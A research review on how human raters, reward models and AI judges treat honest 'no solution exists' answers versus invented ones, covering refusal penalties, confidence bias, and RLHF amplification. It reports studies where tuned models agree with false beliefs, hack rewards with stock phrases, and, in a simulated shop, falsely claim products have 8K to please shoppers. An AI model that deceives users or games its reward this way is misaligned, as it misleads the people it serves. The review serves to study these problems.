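The settings differ a good deal. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of choices between chatbot replies, made for training models to be helpful and harmless. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better reply. The Reddit data pair people's comments under the same post and treat one as preferred if it has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. PRISM's raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion.

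Raters in PRISM marked down both definitive opinions and failures to answer. They seem to have wanted the chatbot to discuss the subject without giving a verdict. Reddit voters preferred definitive answers, and raters in Community Alignment hardly cared whether a recommendation came with conditions. These results don't fit a general preference for certainty, but answers that avoided the question did badly in most of the settings.

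The image feature is the closest these data come to comparing an honest "no" with an empty promise. A text-only chatbot makes a false claim when it says it can generate images, and the honest alternative is to say that it can't. The minus sign means that users chose answers with the false claim slightly less often. This fits the argument that people mark down invented solutions they can easily check, because a user who asks for a picture can see that none has arrived. But only 7 of the 22 Arena features had a statistically significant effect, and 11 features had larger effects than this one, so the 3-point difference may well be chance, and it is not evidence that users rewarded the claim.

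A no-solution answer often corrects an assumption in the question, so the Reddit feature about challenging the premise is also relevant. Comments that avoided challenging the premise gained only one point. The feature's description also covers redirecting and deferring, so the average could hide a preference about corrections alone.

Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so none of these features measures a factual "none exists". "Definitive" on Reddit therefore mostly describes advice, where it is hard to tell whether the confidence was justified. The method also finds correlations and can't prove that a feature caused the choice, though the researchers point out that a model can still learn a correlation. From HH-RLHF, for example, it may learn to avoid any uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible.

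The large Arena penalty for refusals comes specifically from toxic requests. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the researchers found models correctly declining such requests while their rivals produced the sexual or harmful text. Users overwhelmingly chose the text. Because one model could supply what they had asked for, their votes are weak evidence of how they would react if no model could.

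Movva and colleagues also tried to fix this by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of these pairs and training a small reward model on the altered data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, the model scored 8.9 percent with the original labels and 46.2 percent with 1,000 pairs swapped, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Its results on other subjects didn't measurably change. Much of the model's tendency to score refusals low therefore came from a fairly small set of votes.

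The swap also changed the Arena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. Developers could protect correct no-solution answers the same way, but it would take more work. A language model can usually recognize a toxic request from its wording, but someone would have to check separately that no 8K television was in stock.

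### Refusals sorted by reason

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated types of refusal that the combined Arena feature groups together. He used 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single question and two replies. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88 percent of replies it hadn't seen. A "technical" refusal cites the model's limits or a lack of information, while an "ethical" one cites law, morality or safety. A "disclaimer" mentions such a limit but attempts the task.

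| Kind of reply | Won (%) | Lost (%) | Tied (%) | Won, leaving out ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36 | 33 | 31 | 52 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 | 39 | 31 | 43 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 46 | 39 | 26 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 51 | 41 | 14 |

Raw win rates overstate how badly refusals did, because many votes were ties. Almost a third of normal answers ended in a tie, so a refusal's win rate should be compared with 36 percent rather than 50. Ties were even more common for refusals, perhaps because both models often refused the same request. Among votes that picked a winner, technical refusals won about one in four and ethical refusals about one in seven. Against normal answers alone, with ties counted, technical refusals won 13 percent of votes and ethical refusals won 4 percent.

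Pasch then adjusted for which models were competing, the length of both replies and how closely each matched the wording and subject of the prompt. A technical refusal, in which the chatbot admitted a limit and stopped, still lowered the win rate by 21 points, and an ethical refusal lowered it by about 37. A technical disclaimer, in which the chatbot admitted a limit and then made an attempt, lowered it by 10, roughly half as much as a technical refusal. This suggests that users objected to the lack of a result as well as to the admission. The penalty for lacking a result could apply to a no-solution answer too.

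The rest of Pasch's results are harder to apply to answers that say no solution exists. His "technical" category covers both incapacity reports and abstentions, and he didn't check whether either was correct. One of his examples is a chatbot that can't give the current gold price because it lacks live data. A user who preferred a rival answer that quoted a price was right if the rival had live data, but otherwise chose a made-up price. Many of the refusals may also have come from models that could have done the task. The penalty would then be deserved, as in the earlier example where 90 of 100 "cannot be done" answers were wrong.

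Under Pasch's definitions, a correct no-solution answer would usually count as a normal answer, not as part of any penalized group. For example, "None of these televisions has 8K" neither declines the question nor mentions the chatbot's limits. The Arena votes may include many such replies, but their results are combined with those of all other normal answers, so the average doesn't show how raters judged them.

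The wording of a refusal made some difference. Ethical refusals gained 9 points of win rate for each standard deviation of extra length, while technical refusals showed no reliable gain. For each standard deviation of closer match to the prompt, ethical refusals gained 1.6 points and technical ones 2.5. Users were also a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when the reason was plain, choosing them in 11 percent of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request as harmful and 7 percent when it didn't. A longer explanation of why a chatbot lacks live data still doesn't give the user the gold price, but a short proof that an equation has no solution gives the reader information about the equation, so it might help more than these figures suggest.

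### When people know the other answer is false

Arena votes don't show what the voters knew, but participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) were told about the replies they were comparing. The 71 crowdworkers saw pairs of ChatGPT replies about events too recent for the model to know, with instructions saying that one reply admitted it might not know and the other gave false information. They chose the false reply in 247 of 355 comparisons (69.6 percent), which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.83 in its favor.

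Another 80 people made the same kind of choice, then judged whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true. Those who judged wrongly had to wait 30 seconds. Participants chose the false reply 68.25 percent of the time. The wait was a weak deterrent because they had already been told in the instructions which kind of reply was false, and those who chose the false reply judged the sentence correctly 85 percent of the time.

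Most participants preferred a falsehood to an admission of ignorance even though they knew it was false, which challenges the idea that raters choose honest answers once they have the facts. But they had no use for the information, so they lost nothing by picking a false news story and got something to read, whereas a shopper who buys the wrong television loses money. Some may also have taken "prefer" to refer to style. In 60.1 percent of comparisons in a related experiment, participants chose an ordinary reply over a copy with its true sentences underlined and its false ones crossed out, and some commented that the ordinary version looked neater. When the researchers asked directly, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that seeing an admission of ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more.

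The paper's breakdown by gender assigns the 247 choices to the honest reply, although the abstract and main results assign them to the false one. In the second experiment, people who had only finished high school chose the false reply 10 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people with bachelor's degrees and 16 percent for people with graduate degrees. Education is unlikely to have caused such a sharp rise and fall. The statistical tests also treated all the choices as independent, but each person made five, so the evidence is weaker than 355 or 400 independent choices would be.

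*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, found the same order of preference without telling people which replies were false. Its 599 participants rated replies over 18 exchanges with an AI system. For each question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct reply, a false reply and a refusal. Participants were most satisfied with the correct replies, then the false ones, then the refusals. They also rated the false replies as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had noticed something wrong but still preferred the false replies to "I'm unable to answer that question."

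Some refusals explained that the system lacked relevant information or that the information conflicted. These explanations raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also didn't judge the system's other answers to be more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so refusing didn't improve its reputation in Backus and Little's sense.

Every question in this experiment had an answer, so each refusal was a failure. The researchers suggest that refusals frustrate people because they leave the question open, while even a wrong answer seems to settle it. People with a strong need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused, though they rated the individual refusals no more harshly than others did. "No such city exists" settles a question as firmly as the name of a city does. People should therefore accept it more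 readily than a refusal if they mainly dislike open questions, but they may like it no better if they mainly want the name of a city.

### Which faults raters notice

A no-solution answer competes against an invented solution, so raters' choice between them also depends on how heavily they mark down the invention. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* with two groups of crowdworkers. One group marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and the other rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors, using a form of regression that drops predictors that contribute little.

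Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted rating more than any other error. Making factual mistakes or misstating information from the request lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed more about refusals (0.94 out of 1) than about factual mistakes (0.64), which take more work to spot.

The tasks were to summarize a news article, describe a product from its specifications, or explain how to do something. A model could do all of these, so the crowdworkers had good reason to penalize a refusal. The low weight they gave factual mistakes is more worrying for no-solution answers. If a model invents a television when none fits the request, a rater who misses the mistake or deducts little for it has no strong reason to prefer a correct answer of "none".

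Confident wording makes such mistakes harder to notice. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked a sample of the texts for mistakes. Crowdworkers missed more factual mistakes in the authoritative texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more mistakes than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, so the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison.

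Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The researchers caution that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good answers may sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence about RLHF because the two model families also differ in other ways.

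This bias should help a confident no-solution answer as much as an equally confident invented solution. The invention gains an advantage only if models tend to sound less confident when they write "none", or if disappointment with an answer lowers a rater's view of its accuracy. There is some evidence that a poor overall impression can lower accuracy ratings. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts written in reply to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Someone annoyed by "none of these has 8K" might likewise rate it as less accurate.

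### Where raters disagree

These averages can hide strong disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and found that length, format and ambiguous requests were common causes. Refusals that cited the limits of the model's abilities accounted for about 4 percent of the disagreements in each dataset.

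In one example, a user typed "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One model replied that "it is not possible to evaluate the expression", and the other offered a possible interpretation. The expression can be read as 27 minus 7, which is 20, so the first reply was wrong. Raters still disagreed about which reply was better, though one pair can't show how people treat such answers in general.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted nearly as strong a preference between two answers when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. They therefore trained a reward model to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.615 at identifying the pairs in MultiPref that had divided raters, compared with 0.458 for a standard model. It predicted the raters' choices as well as the standard model did.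 If some raters accept "none of these has 8K" because they have checked the product sheet, while others reject it because they haven't, developers could use a wide spread as a sign to recheck the pair before training on it.

The missing comparison between a correct "none" and an invented solution would be cheap to run. Both answers should be equally long and confident and give similar reasons, and half the raters should be able to check the facts. The experiment would also need pairs in which "none" is false, so that raters couldn't succeed by always choosing it. With 200 raters in each group making one choice each, researchers would detect a true 60:40 preference about four times in five. At the 50 cents that Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues paid each participant, each group would cost $100.

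## What reward models and AI judges score higher

In published tests, reward models and AI judges have marked down doubtful wording more than people, who dislike it only mildly. They have marked down ethical refusals less than people do, and undervalued the partial refusals that people prefer to flat ones. When the available documents didn't contain the answer to a question, all 45 scorers tested scored the better reply higher more often than chance, but the typical scorer still scored the worse one higher in 30 percent of pairs. None of these tests was built to compare a correct statement that no solution exists with an invented solution, although two come fairly close.

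### The same answer with a different confidence score

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer confident answers by keeping each answer fixed and changing only its stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a test for reward models in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each answer, such as "Confidence: 9", using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low.

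| Condition | What the reward model compared | What it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Better and worse answers, without scores | Mostly the better answer |
| Reversed | Better answer with a low score, worse answer with a high one | The worse answer much more often than in the original condition |
| Better answer twice | The same answer with a high and a low score | The high score |
| Worse answer twice | The same answer with a high and a low score | The high score |

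The main test covered ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and Tülu 2 DPO, a chat model that can also act as a reward model. In further tests, every reward model favored high confidence, some much more strongly than others. The bias shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers removed the instruction explaining the scores.

Favoring high confidence is reasonable when the answer is good. The fault is in the last row of the table, where a poor answer should score higher if it admits that it may be wrong. Raters probably didn't teach this bias directly, since Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores. The reward models may have generalized from raters' slight preference for answers without hedging, or from good answers that tended to sound sure.

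Like raters' preference for confident wording, this bias hurts a no-solution answer only if the chatbot reports less confidence in it than in an invented solution.

### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common program for the adjustment step in RLHF. Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before it is used. Each pair of answers becomes four, because both the better and the worse answer appear with a high and a low confidence score. The retraining minimizes

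−log σ( R(better, high) − R(better, low) ) − log σ( R(worse, low) − R(worse, high) )

where R is the reward and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss falls when confidence raises the reward of a better answer and lowers the reward of a worse one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from an answer, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and then computes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

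Here r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For an answer with a stated confidence of 90 percent, the adjustment adds 2 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.8 points, if the answer scores 1 point above the average, and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores 1 point below.

The researchers measured the results with expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model's stated confidence is always 90 percent and its accuracy is 70 percent, its error is 0.20. The table gives the errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered without showing its work.

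| Test | Before RLHF | RLHF, ordinary reward model | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

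Both corrections beat the ordinary reward model on all six tests, and did so again with a second model, Mistral 7B. Accuracy stayed about the same. The errors on mathematics remained very large because the model got only about one problem in ten right when it answered without showing its working, yet still reported high confidence.

In the runs behind the "ordinary reward model" column, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward high ones. When the researchers ran standard PPO without those requests, Llama's error was lower than the starting model's on four of the six tests, while Mistral's was slightly higher on five. For Llama, at least, most of the increase in error appeared only when prompts asked for confidence scores, which is good evidence that the reward model's bias toward high confidence caused it.

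These methods correct how confidence is rewarded, but they still rely on the reward model to tell good answers from bad ones. If the reward model scores the invented television above average and the correct answer, "none", below average, PPO-C will raise the reward for confidence in the invented television and lower it for confidence in "none".

Besides preference reward models, rewards based only on correctness may also cause overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward rules on mathematics problems. A small Qwen model became overconfident when its reward depended only on correctness, but was well calibrated under rules based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome.

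### Doubtful wording on correct answers

AI judges show a similar bias when an answer expresses doubt in words. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark made by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "very confidently" to existing answers without changing whether they are right. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

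EMBER has two parts. In one, the judge gets a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and must decide whether the chatbot was correct. In the other, it gets a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction and must pick the correct one. For example, it may have to choose between "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53" and a confident answer of 51.

| AI judge | Correct answers accepted, plain wording (%) | Correct answers accepted, doubtful wording (%) | Correct response picked, both plain (%) | Correct response picked, only it doubtful (%) |
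|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

The first two columns of figures cover 844 correct answers from GPT-4. Llama 3 8B rejected about half of them once phrases expressing doubt were added, even though it was given the reference answers. One of these phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so a judge might have treated some answers as abstentions and overlooked the correct name that followed.

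In the pair test, doubtful wording affected more capable judges less. The loss shrank from 30 points with Llama 3 8B to 5 with GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o marked single answers, those with doubtful wording lost 19 points, far more than with GPT-4 Turbo or even GPT-3.5 Turbo. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore wording in every task. Some alternative prompts helped, but none solved the problem.

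Emphatic wording also hurt correct responses, but less than doubtful wording did. When the correct response was emphatic and the wrong one was plain, Llama 3 8B picked the correct one 67.4 percent of the time and GPT-4o picked it 90.9 percent of the time. Most judges therefore ranked plain wording first, emphatic second and doubtful last, the same order Zhou and colleagues found in a reward model's scores.

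Nine people marked samples of the same answers against the reference. Doubt in an answer hardly affected their accuracy, which was 87.3 percent for plain or emphatic answers and 87.0 percent for answers that expressed doubt. This is consistent with the finding that raters choose doubtful answers less often, because the nine had the reference and were asked only about correctness, whereas ordinary raters often have to guess which answer is right and may use its tone as a clue.

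Wording had a larger effect when the judge couldn't choose on correctness alone. The researchers had Llama 3 70B compare responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither could be correct. The stronger model won 58.6 percent of comparisons with plain wording and 22.8 percent after the researchers added phrases expressing doubt to its responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that drop is a change of about 1.57 in the reward gap, nearly eight times the largest gap that fits the raters' 9 percent penalty for doubtful wording. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and phrases, but it suggests that replacing raters with such a judge could greatly increase the pressure on a model to sound sure.

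### Corrections and refusals

An answer that corrects a user's false belief is closer to a no-solution answer than a hedged answer is. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare replies to prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model scored a convincingly written reply that agreed with the user above a bare truthful correction 95 percent of the time.

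Truthful replies did much better when they also explained why the user was wrong. These replies usually won, though the agreeing reply still won 45 percent of the time on the most challenging misconceptions. Much of the penalty for a bare correction may therefore have come from its lack of content, so a chatbot that lists each television's resolution before concluding "none" should do better than one that only says "none". The remaining losses are harder to justify, since both replies gave reasons and only one was true. They may partly reflect a preference for agreement, which matters less when a shopper simply asks for 8K.

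In a second study from 2025, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Both models rated refusals on ethical grounds considerably more favorably than users had, but they did not do the same for technical refusals, which users had chosen in only 16 percent of comparisons. One plausible reason is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a judge with that training may rate such refusals highly. Few developers have trained models as thoroughly to value an honest report that something can't be done. A no-solution answer gives no ethical reason, so AI judges probably wouldn't rate it more favorably than people do.

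Reward models can also underrate a kind of refusal that people like. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and replies involving potentially harmful requests. Participants reacted best to partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's motivation made almost no difference. Yet the six reward models they tested undervalued partial compliance, and the nine chatbots they examined rarely offered it.

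In this case, tuning a chatbot to raise its reward model score could make it less pleasant for users. A reply such as "None of these has 8K, but the second has the sharpest picture" also gives the user something useful alongside the bad news. People might welcome it for the same reason, and reward models might score it too low as well, but the study covered only policy refusals.

### When the documents contain no answer

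*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on unanswerable questions. It tests 45 reward models and AI judges on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot bases its answer on documents found by a search. In one part of the test, the documents lack the information needed to answer the question. A good reply says so or seeks more information, and a bad one makes something up.

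Accuracy on these abstention pairs ranged from 51.8 to 84.8 percent, with a median of 70.0. Guessing would score 50. The table compares selected scorers' results on these pairs with their results on ordinary questions, where the better reply is the more useful and accurate one.

| Scorer | Kind | Abstention pairs (%) | Ordinary pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward | Reward model | 84.8 | 72.9 |
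| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI judge | 75.8 | 69.8 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | AI judge with special training | 74.2 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | AI judge | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | Reward model | 65.9 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Chat model, scoring by its own probabilities | 53.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | AI judge | 51.8 | 70.8 |

All 45 reward models scored at least 50 percent on the abstention pairs, so none generally favored invented answers. Several dedicated reward models did better on these pairs than on ordinary ones. This is the strongest evidence here that preference training doesn't always produce a scorer that penalizes honest answers reporting no result. Still, 30 of the 45 did worse on the abstention pairs than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that abstention is a weakness for many of them.

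A reward model that scores 70 percent still gives the worse reply a higher reward in the other 30 percent of pairs, and RLHF would make those worse replies more likely. Jin and colleagues separately tested nine chat models that other researchers had tuned to use retrieved documents, measuring the probability each model assigned to the two replies. Six of the nine scored below 50 percent on the abstention pairs.

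Four AI judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) supplied most of the labels in this benchmark by rating the replies on detailed criteria. The researchers kept pairs whose average ratings differed by one to two points. A human annotator relabeled 50 of the abstention pairs, and those labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.84. Because the researchers selected pairs by the gap in ratings, some may compare two abstentions or two attempts of unequal quality, so the scores don't measure only a preference for honesty over invention.

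GPT-4o mini helped set these labels, but its choices between the two replies matched the labels barely more often than chance. Some disagreement is natural because the labels average four judges. The instructions also differed, and detailed criteria may help a judge detect missing evidence that it overlooks when asked which reply is better.

AI judges can at least recognize an abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) compared an AI judge with four human annotators in labeling 120 replies as abstaining or not. The judge agreed with the other annotators at least as often as each person did. So when a judge prefers an invented answer to an abstention, it more likely failed to detect that the evidence was missing, or scored the admission too low, than failed to recognize the abstention.

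These pairs test abstentions. To judge a no-solution answer, a scorer would have to check every item on a complete product sheet, but the right reply would be less in doubt. A benchmark with complete lists would show whether the judges make errors because the truth is hard to find out or because they prefer replies that supply something.

### A written rule against missing conditions

Developers have sometimes written the preference for complete solutions into a judge's instructions. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a dataset of about a million worked solutions to math problems with pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote many of them from a question and a known answer, under instructions to trust the answer and not to ask for more information.

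The researchers then had an AI judge filter the solutions. They instructed it to reject any that expressed doubt, including with phrases like "more conditions are needed" or "the answer seems questionable", that said "let us assume", or that didn't reach the given answer. They treated such phrases as signs of a bad solution because they had noticed that Gemini sometimes wrote them when it couldn't solve a problem naturally.

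The rule makes sense when the problem is sound and its answer key is correct, because "more conditions are needed" is then false and a model shouldn't learn to write it. The rule against "let us assume" also removes some solutions that invent a missing fact. But if a diagram lacks a necessary angle or the answer key is wrong, the filter discards a solution that points this out and may keep one that reaches the expected number through an unstated guess.

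The model was trained to imitate the solutions that passed the filter, so no reward model scored them and no rater compared them. A model can learn from such data that every problem has a solution, even before preference training begins. How many correct reports that no solution exists were filtered out depends on the number of faulty problems in the sources, which the paper doesn't report.

### What newer scorers might change

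Most of the scorers in these tests date from 2023 or 2024. Newer judges may make fewer errors from not knowing whether a task is possible, especially if they can search a catalog or run a program to confirm that "none" is the correct answer. If so, the older results would help explain habits in models trained with the older scorers but would be poor evidence of what developers reward now.

Better knowledge wouldn't remove every bias. An AI judge that can identify "none" as correct may still rate it lower because its instructions ask for helpfulness, much as some raters knowingly chose false news stories. Reward models trained on human preferences also remain easy to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tuned a recent Qwen model to score highly on reward models for clinical counseling and creative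 writing. The rewards kept rising while scores on separate quality tests eventually fell. By the end, about 60 percent of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic".

To address this, the researchers had another language model look for overrewarded habits during training and write penalties for them, which an AI judge then applied. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found didn't prevent the problem. The study didn't test no-solution answers, but inventing a product could be such a habit if the reward model overrates it. It would be harder to catch than "Okay", because the judge would need to check whether the product exists.

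Baldo and colleagues also describe a shift towards rubrics, written lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each reply. They warn that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Under a criterion such as "recommends a specific model", a correct reply of "none of these has 8K" would lose points however capable the judge was. Developers could avoid this by adding a criterion that the reply should say when no model qualifies, if they also give the judge the product sheet.

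## How much preference training changes what models say

In theory, preference training can turn a slight bias against honest answers into an almost complete one. The experiments that come closest to testing this used a simulated shop. After being tuned on the shoppers' choices, a chatbot admitted that a product lacked a requested feature in 26 percent of cases, down from 62 percent. Similar training did much less harm when the shoppers judged the chatbot after finding out whether their purchase met their needs.

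### How a small preference grows

Ideal RLHF multiplies the odds that a model gives one answer rather than a lower-scoring one by exp(gap/β). Here, gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Suppose raters prefer an answer that invents a television over the true answer, "none of these has 8K", in 55 of every 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that split gives a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds of the invented answer rise by a factor of exp(2.0), or about 7.4. If the starting model wrote "none" half the time, the tuned model writes it about 12 percent of the time. With a 60:40 split, the odds rise 58-fold and "none" falls to about 2 percent.

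The result also depends on how often the starting model got the answer right. The table gives the share of "none" answers after tuning with β at 0.1.

| "None" before tuning (%) | After tuning, if raters split 55:45 for the invention (%) | After tuning, if raters split 60:40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 2 |
| 90 | 55 | 14 |
| 99 | 93 | 63 |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any property that an answer either has or lacks, including whether it invents a product. If p is the share of answers with the property before tuning, that share changes by

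p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

where M₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers with the property and M₀ is the average over the others. (Their own β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly split, and close to zero when it nearly always answers the same way. A model that reliably recognizes missing products before tuning therefore has some protection, though a strong enough push can overcome it.

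### Why the real effect may differ

These figures assume that training reaches the ideal result, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and that the gap is the same for every prompt. Real training has limited data and computing power, so it may stop well short of the ideal. A reward model may fail to learn a 55:45 preference, although the tests on hedged answers suggest that it could also exaggerate one. Raters may also favor an invented television but reject an invented solution to an equation, which they can check. If a model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, their effects partly cancel out.

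Tuning can make invented answers less common even when a clear majority of raters prefer them. Shapira and colleagues constructed cases in which a few very highly rated answers reverse the outcome, and the same could happen in the shop example. Suppose every answer that invents a television earns a reward of 1. Among the "none" answers, 95 percent are bare statements that earn 0, while 5 percent list each television's resolution and earn 3. Raters would choose the invented television in about 70 percent of comparisons. If the model initially gave "none" answers half the time, tuning with β at 1 would lower their share to 42 percent. Stronger tuning, with β at 0.5, would raise it to 74 percent, and nearly all of those answers would include the list. Strong tuning could therefore make a model more honest if it sometimes explains its "none" well.

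### A test with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies supporting the user and 64 correcting the user. Three public reward models trained on human choices then scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 0.4 billion.

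To see how such scores affect behavior, the researchers had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies has a similar effect to tuning the model harder. As the number of candidates grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others.

They also found that a version of the model tuned with PPO agreed with false beliefs more often than the version before that tuning. This is harder to explain, since the measured rewards were higher for correction on most prompts. The reward gaps may have been larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher, or the tuned model's developers may have used a different reward model. The instructions could also have made the agreeing replies warmer or more assertive, in which case some of the measured gap reflects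 style.

Findings about sycophancy only partly apply to no-solution answers, because a shopper who asks for an 8K television may not hold any false belief. But one of the paper's untested conjectures may apply to both. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because raters may favor answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. Someone who wants an 8K television may also rate an answer of "none" more harshly than a paid annotator who isn't buying one.

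### A shop with hidden product facts

The 8K example comes from a training experiment by Liang and colleagues that did involve missing products. The shop sells televisions and nine other kinds of product, such as laptops. Each scenario offers three products of one kind. Only the chatbot can see the sheet listing each product's price and eight other features, and the shopper sees at most the prices.

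Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper. It consulted two stores' chatbots and chose the store whose service it found more satisfactory. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons, set aside 1,000 for validation, and used the rest to tune two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, trying both PPO and DPO.

The tuned chatbots were scored by the shopper's "true utility": −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable one. If two TVs have 8K, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77, the lower price divided by the higher.

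As tuning went on, the shopper's satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Llama 2 7B tuned with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, lower than the 0 it would have scored by persuading every shopper to buy nothing. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below 0, so the shopper must have bought an unsuitable product in at least 71 percent of the tests.

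DPO did less damage, with an average utility of −0.51 and almost the same satisfaction. One likely reason is that only PPO lets the chatbot find new claims that a reward model scores too highly.

In the 8K example, Llama 2 7B told the shopper after tuning that options A and C both had 8K, although neither did. In another case, two of the televisions had 8K, and the chatbot correctly named them but then recommended a cheaper third set as the most affordable one with 8K, although the sheet didn't specify that set's resolution. A false claim can therefore replace a real but worse solution, as well as a correct answer that no solution exists.

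### What happened to honest answers about a missing feature

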